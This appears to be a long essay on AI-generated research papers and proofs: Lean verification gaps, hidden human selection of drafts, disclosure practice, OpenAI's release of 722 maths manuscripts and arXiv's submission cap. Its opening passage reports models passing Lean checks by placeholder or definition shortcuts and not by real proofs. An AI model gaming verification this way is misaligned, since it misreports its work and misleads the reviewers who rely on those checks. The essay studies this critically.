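Models sometimes take shortcuts, such as using a placeholder that makes Lean accept a claim without proof. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, an audit of 44 model-written proofs rejected 19 that relied on it. The placeholder is easy to catch because Lean can list every assumption behind a proof. Shortcuts in definitions are harder to catch because a definition affects what the statement means, not which assumptions the proof uses, so the list doesn't reveal them. In one 2026 project, 34 of 71 Lean tasks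 passed because of one.

A correct proof can also establish only an empty or trivial statement. The statement "every whole number that is both even and odd is greater than a million" is true because no such number exists, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Something similar happened in work on kinetic theory, which describes how large numbers of particles move. One statement referred to a class of functions, but the formal definition of that class allowed only the function that is zero everywhere. Lean accepted the statement as written, and a human reviewer noticed that it held only trivially.

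The accompanying text can also overstate what the proof shows. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, covers only fluids driven by a smooth outside force. Lean doesn't check the headline, so it would accept the same proof even if the headline left out the force.

A person who signs a paper with a Lean proof can skip the proof but must read the formal statement and every definition it uses, and compare them with the claim in the paper. They should look for missing or extra conditions, and ask for at least one meaningful example that satisfies all the conditions. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions are much shorter, but it still requires someone who can read Lean and knows the subject.

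Gusev and Bernal Neira think agents could make this comparison too, and suggest rechecking a random sample to measure how often people and agents get it wrong. Their own agents proved some of their results in Lean, but Gusev and Bernal Neira have not yet checked whether the formal statements match the claims in the drafts.

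## Human work that the finished paper does not show

Someone has to check a formal statement against the claim in the paper, but readers may never learn who did it or how long it took. The same is true of most orchestration, the human work of running a pipeline. Hidden orchestration is the part that neither the paper nor its disclosures show.

Suppose the postdoc in the memory example chose her topic because the experiments were cheap and finished overnight. She rewrote the pipeline's instructions after a few bad runs and then ran it 20 times. She threw away 19 of the drafts, redrew a figure in the remaining one, cut a paragraph that made no sense and sent the paper to a conference. According to the paper, a pipeline carried out the study from a one-sentence objective. That is true of the run that produced the paper, but most readers would greatly underestimate how much work she did.

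Some developers list this work. *CodeScientist* (2025) describes a pipeline in which people pick the papers that ideas start from, supply blocks of code, choose which ideas to run, comment briefly on each idea and check the results. When the developers left people out, the pipeline often repeated ideas and more of its experiments failed. That run produced two candidate discoveries from 100 ideas. In a separate test on 50 ideas, dropping only the experts' comments seemed to cut the candidate discoveries from six to four. These numbers are small, but they suggest that brief expert comments can matter.

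Scientists rarely list their abandoned experiments in ordinary papers either. Leaving out work matters more when the authors claim that a machine did the research by itself, because the omission makes that claim misleading. Pipelines also make extra attempts so easy that readers can no longer assume there were only a few.

### What one good draft out of twenty shows

If each draft has a one-in-ten chance of passing peer review and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty drafts passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

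A single success is weak evidence about a pipeline when its developers may have produced many drafts and announced only one that passed. Suppose one pipeline's drafts pass 10% of the time and another's pass 90% of the time. If each produced one draft, a pass would be nine times as likely from the better pipeline. If each produced twenty, the chance of at least one pass would be 88% for the worse pipeline and almost 100% for the better one, so the announcement of a success would hardly help a reader tell them apart.

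Drafts from one pipeline tend to share weaknesses, so the real chance is probably below 88%. If all twenty drafts always passed or failed together, making more of them would not help. Somebody also has to recognise the good draft, because one picked at random would pass only 10% of the time. If the postdoc can spot it, much of the success is due to her judgment.

Choosing the most impressive result can also mean choosing a mistake. If one of the 20 runs gave the full-transcript baseline too little computing power, that run would probably show the largest advantage for summaries and so be the one selected.

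*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) scored AI-generated ideas by how closely they matched the decisions in human papers. The mean score was 0.15 across all ideas but 0.29 for the best idea per paper, so reporting only the best would nearly double the apparent score. Real research has no human paper to compare with, so finding the best idea takes judgment or more experiments. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes generating about ten ideas for each starting paper to get one success. People rejected some of the ideas, and others did no better than the existing method.

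### The AI Scientist's peer-review trial

The AI Scientist's developers ran their peer-review trial at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), with the organisers' consent. Lu and colleagues report how much the system generated for each of the three papers they submitted:

| Subject of the paper | Ideas | Experiment attempts | Write-ups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
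| Compositional regularization | 25 | 8 | 24 | Above the acceptance threshold |
| Label noise | The same 25 | 6 | 7 | Rejected |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Rejected |

People chose three of the 37 write-ups that came from 161 ideas and 30 experiment attempts. The successful paper, reprinted in full in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), tested a way of training neural networks to combine familiar parts in new ways and reported that it did not work as hoped. This suited a workshop that wanted negative results.

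People filtered the output at every stage. They first kept ideas that fitted the workshop and that current models could realistically carry out. They then dropped experiments whose code failed or did not test the hypothesis. Finally, they looked for drafts of the right length with no broken citations or missing figures. Three of the eight authors are credited with checking the code and reading many of the generated papers to select the submissions.

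The pest paper required human work beyond selection. Real-world data often needs manual preparation, so the researchers picked several datasets themselves, including one of crop pests and one of chest X-rays. They also changed the prompt to steer ideas towards areas such as agriculture and public health, and chose the one idea out of 136 that suited the pest data.

Nobody edited the three papers. The workshop's reviewers assessed 43 submissions and knew that some came from an AI system, but not which ones. They gave the successful paper scores of 6, 7 and 6. Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance to do with all three. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so it would have accepted about two of three typical papers. One out of three is a modest result for papers that people had selected so carefully.

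Shorter accounts left out most of the human work. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) says that people "merely" supplied a broad topic and picked three papers. It doesn't mention the datasets, the altered prompt or the number of write-ups, although it does say the team encouraged the system to repeat the experiments it had selected for the papers. A year later, Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready* described a paper written "without human involvement" within 15 hours for about $140, and compared this with the semester a graduate student might need. Neither figure seems to include the hours people spent reading drafts.

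Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, called Sakana's results "a bit misleading" in EMEA Tribune's *Sakana claims its AI-generated paper passed peer review*. People had picked the papers they thought might be accepted, so he concluded that the trial showed what humans and AI can do together.

Lu and colleagues reply that without any filtering the system would have produced the same papers, along with many others, at a higher total cost. This is a good defence of the claim that an AI system can write such a paper, and the successful paper seems to support that claim. But the defence doesn't show how often the system can do so, and somebody still had to choose which three drafts to send. It is weaker for the pest paper, which might never have existed if people had not chosen the dataset and rewritten the prompt.

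Lu and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the counts and the selection criteria. Without these, critics could not have worked out how much selection there was.

### What people did for Carl

Carl is an AI system from the startup Autoscience Institute. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), Autoscience submitted four of Carl's papers to ICLR workshops and three were accepted, "with varying levels of human input". The reviewers did not know that an AI system had written them.

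AI News (2025) reports that people told Carl to continue or stop at certain stages, corrected the citations and formatting by hand, and copied text between Carl and models it could not reach automatically. For the first paper, they also helped write the related work section and polished the language. Autoscience says that the signals to continue or stop did not influence the specifics of the research. But stopping a project determines which papers will exist, so it is a form of run selection even if nobody changes the experiments.

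People therefore did more of the writing for Carl's first paper than for the AI Scientist's submissions. Autoscience also reports that its staff reviewed every line of Carl's code and reran the experiments before submission. Anyone signing a paper would have good reason to want these checks, so a paper with more human input may be safer to sign.

Sakana and Autoscience disagree about whose result was more impressive. Lu and colleagues point out that Carl's papers went to a track for very short papers with lower standards, and that reviewers on average recommended rejecting them. Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote...*, reports Autoscience's argument that Carl had three of four papers accepted, against Sakana's one of three, and that Carl's papers went through the final stage of review. Autoscience also said that a later, full-length Carl paper needed only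 minor edits to citations and formatting.

Neither acceptance rate means much unless readers know how many drafts were produced. Lu and colleagues report that number, but AI News and Undark do not say how many papers Carl produced before Autoscience chose four. Choosing the best of many runs has since become part of the company's method. Its chief executive, Eliot Cowan, says in Buntz (2026), *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*, that it is "incredibly useful" to have 100 systems work towards one goal and take the best result. He also says the company sometimes produces more papers than its staff can read.

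### What 24 systems disclose

In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) checked what outsiders can inspect for 24 working systems. They searched for work published from 2023 to June 2026, added a few older or neighbouring systems for contrast, and read each paper in full along with any released code.

| What the developers release or report | Systems |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 of 24 (83%) |
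| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| Random seeds or records of the run | 9 (38%) |
| How they selected results | 16 (67%) |
| At least one point where people take part | 21 (88%) |
| A method for checking novelty | 9 (38%) |

An outsider can use the released code to run the system again, but the new run may produce a different paper. Finding out what happened in the original run usually requires its records, which most of these developers do not release. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code still works.

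The 88% figure includes every system with at least one disclosed point of human involvement, even if a person only supplied a topic. It therefore doesn't show how many hours people worked or how often they rewrote the prompts. The other three systems run without people once somebody starts them.

Selection is better documented than critics of these systems might expect, but the figure is uncertain. A second person independently classified ten of the systems and agreed with the first in 90% of cases on released materials, 60% on both selection and novelty checks, and 50% on the level of autonomy. This person read only abstracts, which rarely mention such details, so some of the disagreement probably comes from missing information. Nobody repeated the classification of human involvement, so its reliability is unknown.

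Ding and colleagues turned the audit into a checklist for reviewers. For each item that developers should disclose, the checklist gives the failure that disclosing it helps catch and the least evidence a reviewer should accept. This is more useful than a general request for transparency because a reviewer can see which part is missing.

### Whether the work shrank or moved

To find out whether a pipeline saves human work, a lab should count everyone's hours on setup, selection, repair and checking as well as writing. The count should include time spent on discarded runs, and the papers being compared should be about equally good. Suppose the postdoc had also written an earlier paper without a pipeline:

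| Task | Hours without the pipeline | Hours with the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem and setting up | 10 | 30 |
| Running experiments | 60 | 5 |
| Writing | 40 | 5 |
| Choosing among runs and drafts | 0 | 25 |
| Repairing code, figures and text | 10 | 25 |
| Checking | 20 | 50 |
| **Total** | **140** | **140** |

The postdoc's hours for experiments and writing fell by 90%, from 100 to 10, but her total working hours did not change. If she reported only the hours for experiments and writing, the pipeline would appear to save her 90 hours.

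The result could change with more papers. If the same setup served ten papers, it would take 3 hours per paper instead of 30, and the total would fall to 113 hours, a real reduction in work. If she skipped the checking, the total would fall to 90 hours, but reviewers and readers would have to find the errors instead. A fair comparison therefore has to hold the amount of checking constant, or at least report it.

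There is little evidence from real projects. *From Replacement to Orchestration* (Boussaid, Heemskerk and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents move the bottleneck in corporate research from doing experiments to directing them. Marc Heemskerk, who heads an innovation office at the chip-equipment maker ASML, expects that validating results will be the difficult part. This is plausible, but it rests on four interviews, and three of the interviewees co-wrote the paper. The paper also points out that researchers already spend much of their time on unseen work such as cleaning data, configuring tools and writing documentation. If agents took over enough of that, researchers' total work could fall even if they did more checking.

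### What a useful disclosure contains

A sentence such as "We used AI to prepare this manuscript" tells readers almost nothing about orchestration. For the memory paper, a useful disclosure could be five short statements:

- The postdoc chose the topic partly because the experiments were cheap, and rewrote the instructions after the early runs failed.
- She then ran the pipeline 20 times and chose the draft in which summaries won by the largest margin.
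- She redrew one figure and cut one paragraph.
- She looked up every reference but did not read the code.
- The logs of all the runs, including the early ones, are available on request.

The second and fourth statements take little time to write. A careful reader would doubt the size of the effect after reading the second, and a reviewer would know where to look after reading the fourth.

Authors need to keep more detailed logs of how they used AI. *Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) says they should keep at least the model's name and version, its settings, the prompts and conversations, the output, and a record of what people changed. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) suggests describing each part of the text separately, down to single paragraphs if necessary. One label for the whole paper would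 hide the difference between a paragraph that AI generated and a person carefully reviewed, and one that a person wrote and AI only corrected. Neither proposal focuses on discarded runs, so authors would still have to record how many there were and why they chose the run they reported.

*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) asked 109 computer scientists to rate the need to disclose AI use in 21 research tasks, from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always necessary). Generating synthetic data scored 4.02, proposing hypotheses 3.54 and writing code 2.96, and language editing ranked near the bottom. Ratings rose by about half a point when AI did most of the work and people supervised it loosely, as in many pipelines.

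Mohapatra and Pruthi then used a language model to analyse 13,867 disclosure statements from two 2025–26 conferences, ICLR and EMNLP. Practice was quite different from what the survey respondents wanted:

| | Survey | ICLR 2026 submissions | EMNLP 2025 accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors state that they take responsibility | 71% expect it | 23% of statements | 2% of statements |
| Authors report AI language editing | Rarely necessary | 96.5% | 81.4% |
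| Authors report AI-generated synthetic data | Usually necessary | 2.1% | 2.5% |

Far more authors probably used AI for editing than for making data, so the last two rows don't prove that authors hid anything. The survey may also overstate what most researchers expect, because people with strong opinions were more likely to answer it. It didn't ask whether a disclosure should include the number of runs, so we can't tell from it whether researchers would want to know this.

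In Mohapatra and Pruthi's template, authors state which important tasks they used AI for, which they did not, how they checked the output, and that they take responsibility. The template would clearly improve on current practice, but a postdoc could complete it truthfully without mentioning the 19 discarded drafts.

### Burden, stigma and unverifiable claims

Detailed disclosure takes time, and reviewers may not read it. Xexéo cites an argument by Resnik and Hosseini that authors should disclose AI use only when it is intentional, significant and relevant to judging the work. The number of runs meets that standard when it affects the strength of the evidence, but a corrected comma does not. Software can collect most of the record as the pipeline runs, so people mainly need to describe their own decisions. Xexéo mentions an online form called DAISY that made disclosures more complete without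 necessarily making authors less comfortable.

Stigma is harder to deal with. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a study in which readers gave abstracts labelled as fully AI-written the lowest ratings for quality and trust. They also warn that authors who disclose using AI for translation may reveal that English is not their first language, and suggest hiding such statements from reviewers. That works for language help, but not for run selection, which reviewers need to know about.

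Conference rules can add to the pressure to play down AI's role. Yanan Sui, a senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow papers written purely by AI. A company selling an autonomous system has an incentive to play up AI's role.

The most serious objection is that nobody can easily check what authors report about themselves. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement of about 150 words in 95 ICLR submissions by unrelated authors. It said that AI had helped only with the language and that the authors took full responsibility. It may have been accurate for some of the papers, but the authors clearly did not write it to describe their own work. A standard template could make such copying more common unless editors insist that authors describe their own checks.

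Records are better evidence than statements, although they can be incomplete too. Binkyte and colleagues suggest that authors with confidential logs publish a hash, a short string of characters that is calculated from a file and changes if the file is altered. An editor could later confirm that a log has not changed since submission, but not that it includes every run. Nihar Shah, one of the researchers who tested how much logs help auditors, told Undark that journals and conferences should audit the logs and code of AI research.

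An audit would work better if authors committed to a number of runs beforehand, as clinical researchers register a trial before they see its results. Fujimura similarly set out to report every run. An editor who doubted the reported number of runs could ask for the model provider's bill, which is harder to alter than a lab's own notes.

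## Who decides to publish, and who pays for the checking

A full record of the runs lets an editor see how a paper was produced, but somebody still has to decide whether other people should spend time on it. The postdoc in the memory example threw away 19 of her 20 drafts. If she had submitted all 20, and three reviewers had spent four hours on each, the reviewing would have taken 240 hours, while submitting the papers would have taken her minutes.

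Publishing a paper is a separate decision from finishing it. Publishing passes much of the work of checking to readers, moderators and reviewers, who have no say in how many papers a pipeline produces. In October 2026, OpenAI passed this work to mathematicians when it published 722 manuscripts in one day.

### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI said in a 21 September statement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The same model had produced the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI gave no proofs at that point and said its staff were discussing how best to inform mathematicians.

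On 6 October, OpenAI put the manuscripts in a public GitHub repository and explained the release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the manuscripts fall into 372 groups of results, and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore produced a result for about 9% of the problems. Nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent.

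In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted what the release contained. By OpenAI's account, 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. About 42% of the 372 (roughly 156) have a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI supplied prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Leech and colleagues also point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement implied a success rate of 45%. The two rates may cover different sets of problems, but anyone who saw only the earlier one would have expected far fewer failures.

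OpenAI warned in the repository's notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). The company withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of one sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

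Seventeen problems in 722 manuscripts is only about 2%, but nobody could have read most of the manuscripts in four days. Some of the papers also depend on others. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution, relies on two other new results from the release that nobody had confirmed by then. Readers would do well to start with the papers that others depend on.

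### What the mathematicians asked for

OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an advisory board. The mathematicians instead created an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members explain on the group's home page that they take no payment and have no power over any company's decisions, for which the company remains responsible.

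The group asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies and published its recommendations on 29 September in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated paper and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI wants that person to follow the usual customs: post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. Most of the recommendations concern results that nobody understands yet. OpenAI followed some of them:

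| What AGMAI asked AI labs to do | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Continued |
| Search the literature, credit earlier ideas and rewrite each proof in a conventional style | Released write-ups with incomplete citations, and promised better ones in future releases |
| Use a repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own, and said it was exploring alternatives hosted by the community |
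| Publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | Gave prompts and summaries for ten results, and estimates of the computing used |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state the status of the rest | Supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of results and warned about the others |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many similar ones the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the problems attempted |
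| Pay for work that helps people understand the results, and let independent nonprofits choose the projects | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

AGMAI thinks a lab should do its own literature search and rewriting because language models make both easy. OpenAI had only a week between the recommendations and the release, but it chose the date.

OpenAI said it wanted the results to help other mathematicians make progress, and that it published details of its methods for transparency. It defended tests on internal models as a way to speed up the development of scientific tools, and said it was working to release the model. These are reasonable arguments for testing the model and sharing what it found, but not for leaving mathematicians to find the missing citations.

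Some mathematicians objected to the whole project. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes an earlier open letter in which more than two dozen Fields Medal winners warned that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. The Association for Human Mathematics, or AHM (2026), called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It also denied that the release advances mathematics. AHM's position seems to be roughly that mathematics advances only when people understand the results. Without that definition, its denial is hard to accept for the results with Lean proofs.

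### Releasing at once or checking first

AGMAI wanted results "as soon as possible", but it also wanted the labs to do a lot of work on them first. There are good arguments for both.

While a lab keeps a proof private, other people may spend months on a problem it has already solved, and a doctoral student could lose a thesis topic. Publication also lets many specialists look for mistakes at once, which may be why the sign error was found so quickly. A lab that delays also has to decide who may see the work in the meantime. On 27 October, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quoted a later AGMAI statement about work that OpenAI was still holding back. OpenAI had asked certain scientists to lead the work and said it was waiting for a complete Lean proof. AGMAI replied that everyone should have the same access, and that there was no scientific reason to wait because,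 by OpenAI's own account, the Lean proof was now finished.

On the other hand, if a lab checks a proof before release, the work is done once. If it doesn't, many readers may each have to do it. The lab also has the model and the money. Releasing a doubtful proof of a famous problem can hold up other people, who can't safely build on it and may not want to spend a year on their own proof. A Lean proof would almost certainly have exposed the sign error before two other papers depended on it.

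The best compromise is probably to separate quick checks from slow ones. A lab needs only days to search the literature, rewrite a proof and have a second model look for errors, so it should do all of this before release. Complete formalisation and expert reading may take months, but they need not delay publication if the lab states how far each result has been checked and helps to pay for the remaining checks. AGMAI's recommendations come close to this, since they let a lab publish before formalisation is complete if completing it would cause an unacceptable delay.

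This compromise suits mathematics because a wrong proof rarely hurts anyone while people are still checking it. It would be reckless for a paper about a drug dose, because a doctor might act on the paper the next day.

### About four years of reading

If an expert needed ten hours to read each manuscript in the release, reading them all would take 7,220 hours, or about four working years of 1,800 hours each. Ten hours is an assumption, and it is too low for some of the papers, one of which is 199 pages long. At forty hours each, the total would be about sixteen working years.

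Lean proofs greatly reduce the checking time for readers who only want to know whether a theorem is correct. If 42% of the manuscripts had Lean proofs and checking each formal statement took an hour, the total would fall from 7,220 hours to about 4,500. If all of them had Lean proofs, it would fall to 722 hours, or less than five months of work. But when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Some of these comparisons are easy. For example, the formal statement of the 199-page paper's result is nine lines long and uses a standard definition from Lean's library.

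Reading the results costs more than producing them did. OpenAI said the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. For 372 results, that is between $37,000 and $372,000. If an expert's time costs $100 an hour, 7,220 hours of reading would cost $722,000. The comparison leaves out failed attempts and the cost of training the model, but OpenAI chose to bear those costs.

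Four years of work is a lot even for a field with thousands of researchers, because only a few people can judge each paper, and journals and students already need those people's time. Scientific American expected mathematicians to need months to work through the release, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

They also have to choose what to read without knowing how long it will stay important. The 199-page paper proves part of what the Riemann hypothesis says about the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. By 27 November, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) listed the full hypothesis among the problems solved with AI. The 199-page paper's methods may still be useful, but anyone who read it only for that theorem got less than two months' use from it.

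So far, volunteers are doing much of the repair work. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to improve OpenAI's write-ups, which they say "can be difficult to understand and can have incomplete citations". One person's repairs can help every later reader, but people outside OpenAI are doing work that AGMAI had asked the labs to do themselves.

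Universities could at least reward checking. Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard in October, and in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) they recommend changing academic incentives as the value of different kinds of scholarly work changes. They want mathematicians to get recognition for helping the profession adapt and credit for taking part in large collaborations. They admit that many of the changes may temporarily place greater burdens on faculty. Recognition would help a young mathematician who spends a term correcting AI-written proofs, but it wouldn't give them more time for the work.

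AGMAI's proposal that the lab should pay is fairer, because the lab decides how much to publish. Paying also gives the lab a reason to hold back results that aren't worth reading. But the number of specialists can't grow quickly, even with more money, so a lab that pays well should still release results no faster than the available readers can check them.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

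arXiv has a similar problem with thousands of separate authors. Under a policy that it announced on 1 October 2026, a researcher may submit two papers per calendar month and have three active submissions at a time. Gault (2026), a reporter for 404 Media, writes that moderators could already limit how much a person submitted, but at their own discretion. The new limit applies to everyone.

Submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. arXiv reported more "thin papers of narrow scope", more studies split into several papers, and more dense AI-written papers. Dietterich told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which can delay other people's papers by days or weeks. If he is right, a limit per person is sensible. It is also much easier to apply than arXiv's one-year ban, because a moderator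 doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

Submissions still rose in October, the first month of the cap, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily average rose by only about 1%. Over the previous two years, submissions had grown by an average of almost 3% a month. The cap may therefore have slowed the growth a little, though one month is too short to tell. It could not have reduced the total much if most of the growth comes from people who submit one or two papers each.

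The main complaint against the cap is that it also restricts careful authors. Times Higher Education reports that prolific authors say there are explanations for their output. A supervisor who submits papers for several students could reach the limit even if none of the papers is poor, while someone who submits two worthless papers a month would stay within it. Most careful authors would lose little by waiting a few weeks to post a third paper, but in a fast-moving field that delay can decide who was first. arXiv could reduce the unfairness by allowing more papers from authors whose earlier submissions caused no trouble, but moderators would then have to spend time judging people's records.

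People can also avoid the cap. Members of a group could take turns submitting, and a company can publish on its own site. OpenAI put 722 manuscripts on GitHub in a day, while one person posting two papers a month would have needed 30 years to put them on arXiv.

### Four gates

The cap is one of four places where somebody can stop or slow a paper:

| Gate | Who does the work | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
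| Author restraint | The people who would sign or release the paper | Papers from authors who gain by publishing more, and errors the authors don't know about |
| Limits on volume | Authors, who choose what to send, and staff, who enforce the limit | Bad papers within the limit, and papers that authors post elsewhere |
| Proof of checking before submission | Authors or labs, with someone to inspect the proof | False or incomplete records, and errors the checks don't cover |
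| Peer review | Reviewers and editors, often unpaid | Most subtle errors, faults that the manuscript doesn't show, and papers that never go to a journal |

When authors hold back a paper, no one else has to spend time on it. This depends on someone asking whether a correct result is also worth other people's time, and Brune and van Erven say humans must continue to make that judgment. Holding back a paper doesn't require hiding it. The postdoc can put her 19 discarded drafts in an archive and report the number in the paper, so that an investigator can find them but no reviewer has to read them.

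Authors can't be relied on to limit how much they publish when they benefit from volume. A researcher with a quota of papers will probably fill it, and a company can gain publicity by releasing hundreds of results at once. AGMAI strongly recommended that labs not use mathematical results to market their models while ignoring the harm to mathematicians.

Limits on the number of papers work even on authors who don't care about anyone else's time, but they apply equally to a definitive study and a worthless one. A journal could instead limit a single type of paper, as in the proposal to reserve slots for fully automated work. This would keep such papers from crowding out others, provided authors are honest about how they produced them.

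Peer review is the last check and takes the most work from other people. Reviewers are good at judging whether a result matters and whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. But they miss most errors, and using them to find invented references or missing files wastes their time.

Proof of checking is the most promising requirement for publishing AI-drafted papers because the work it takes rises with the number of papers an author submits. If each paper needs five hours of documented checks, an author with 20 papers needs 100 hours of checks or has to publish fewer. The form of proof would depend on the field. In mathematics, it could be a Lean proof and the name of a person who compared the formal statement with the paper's claim. For an experiment, it could be the complete workflow record and the output of a rerun by someone outside the team.

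This would put researchers without computing budgets or colleagues to help at a disadvantage. A lone researcher may have no one to repeat an experiment, while a rich company can pay to repeat it a hundred times. Journals could reduce the problem by asking for less when authors did the work by hand, or by running the checks for authors who can't afford them. They would also need to inspect a random sample of the records, or authors would soon learn to generate convincing fakes.

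For the memory paper, the proof could be a short file of results from running the full-transcript method under both methods' settings. A moderator could confirm in a minute that the file was there. The postdoc would have had to run the test before submitting the paper, and would then probably never have submitted it.
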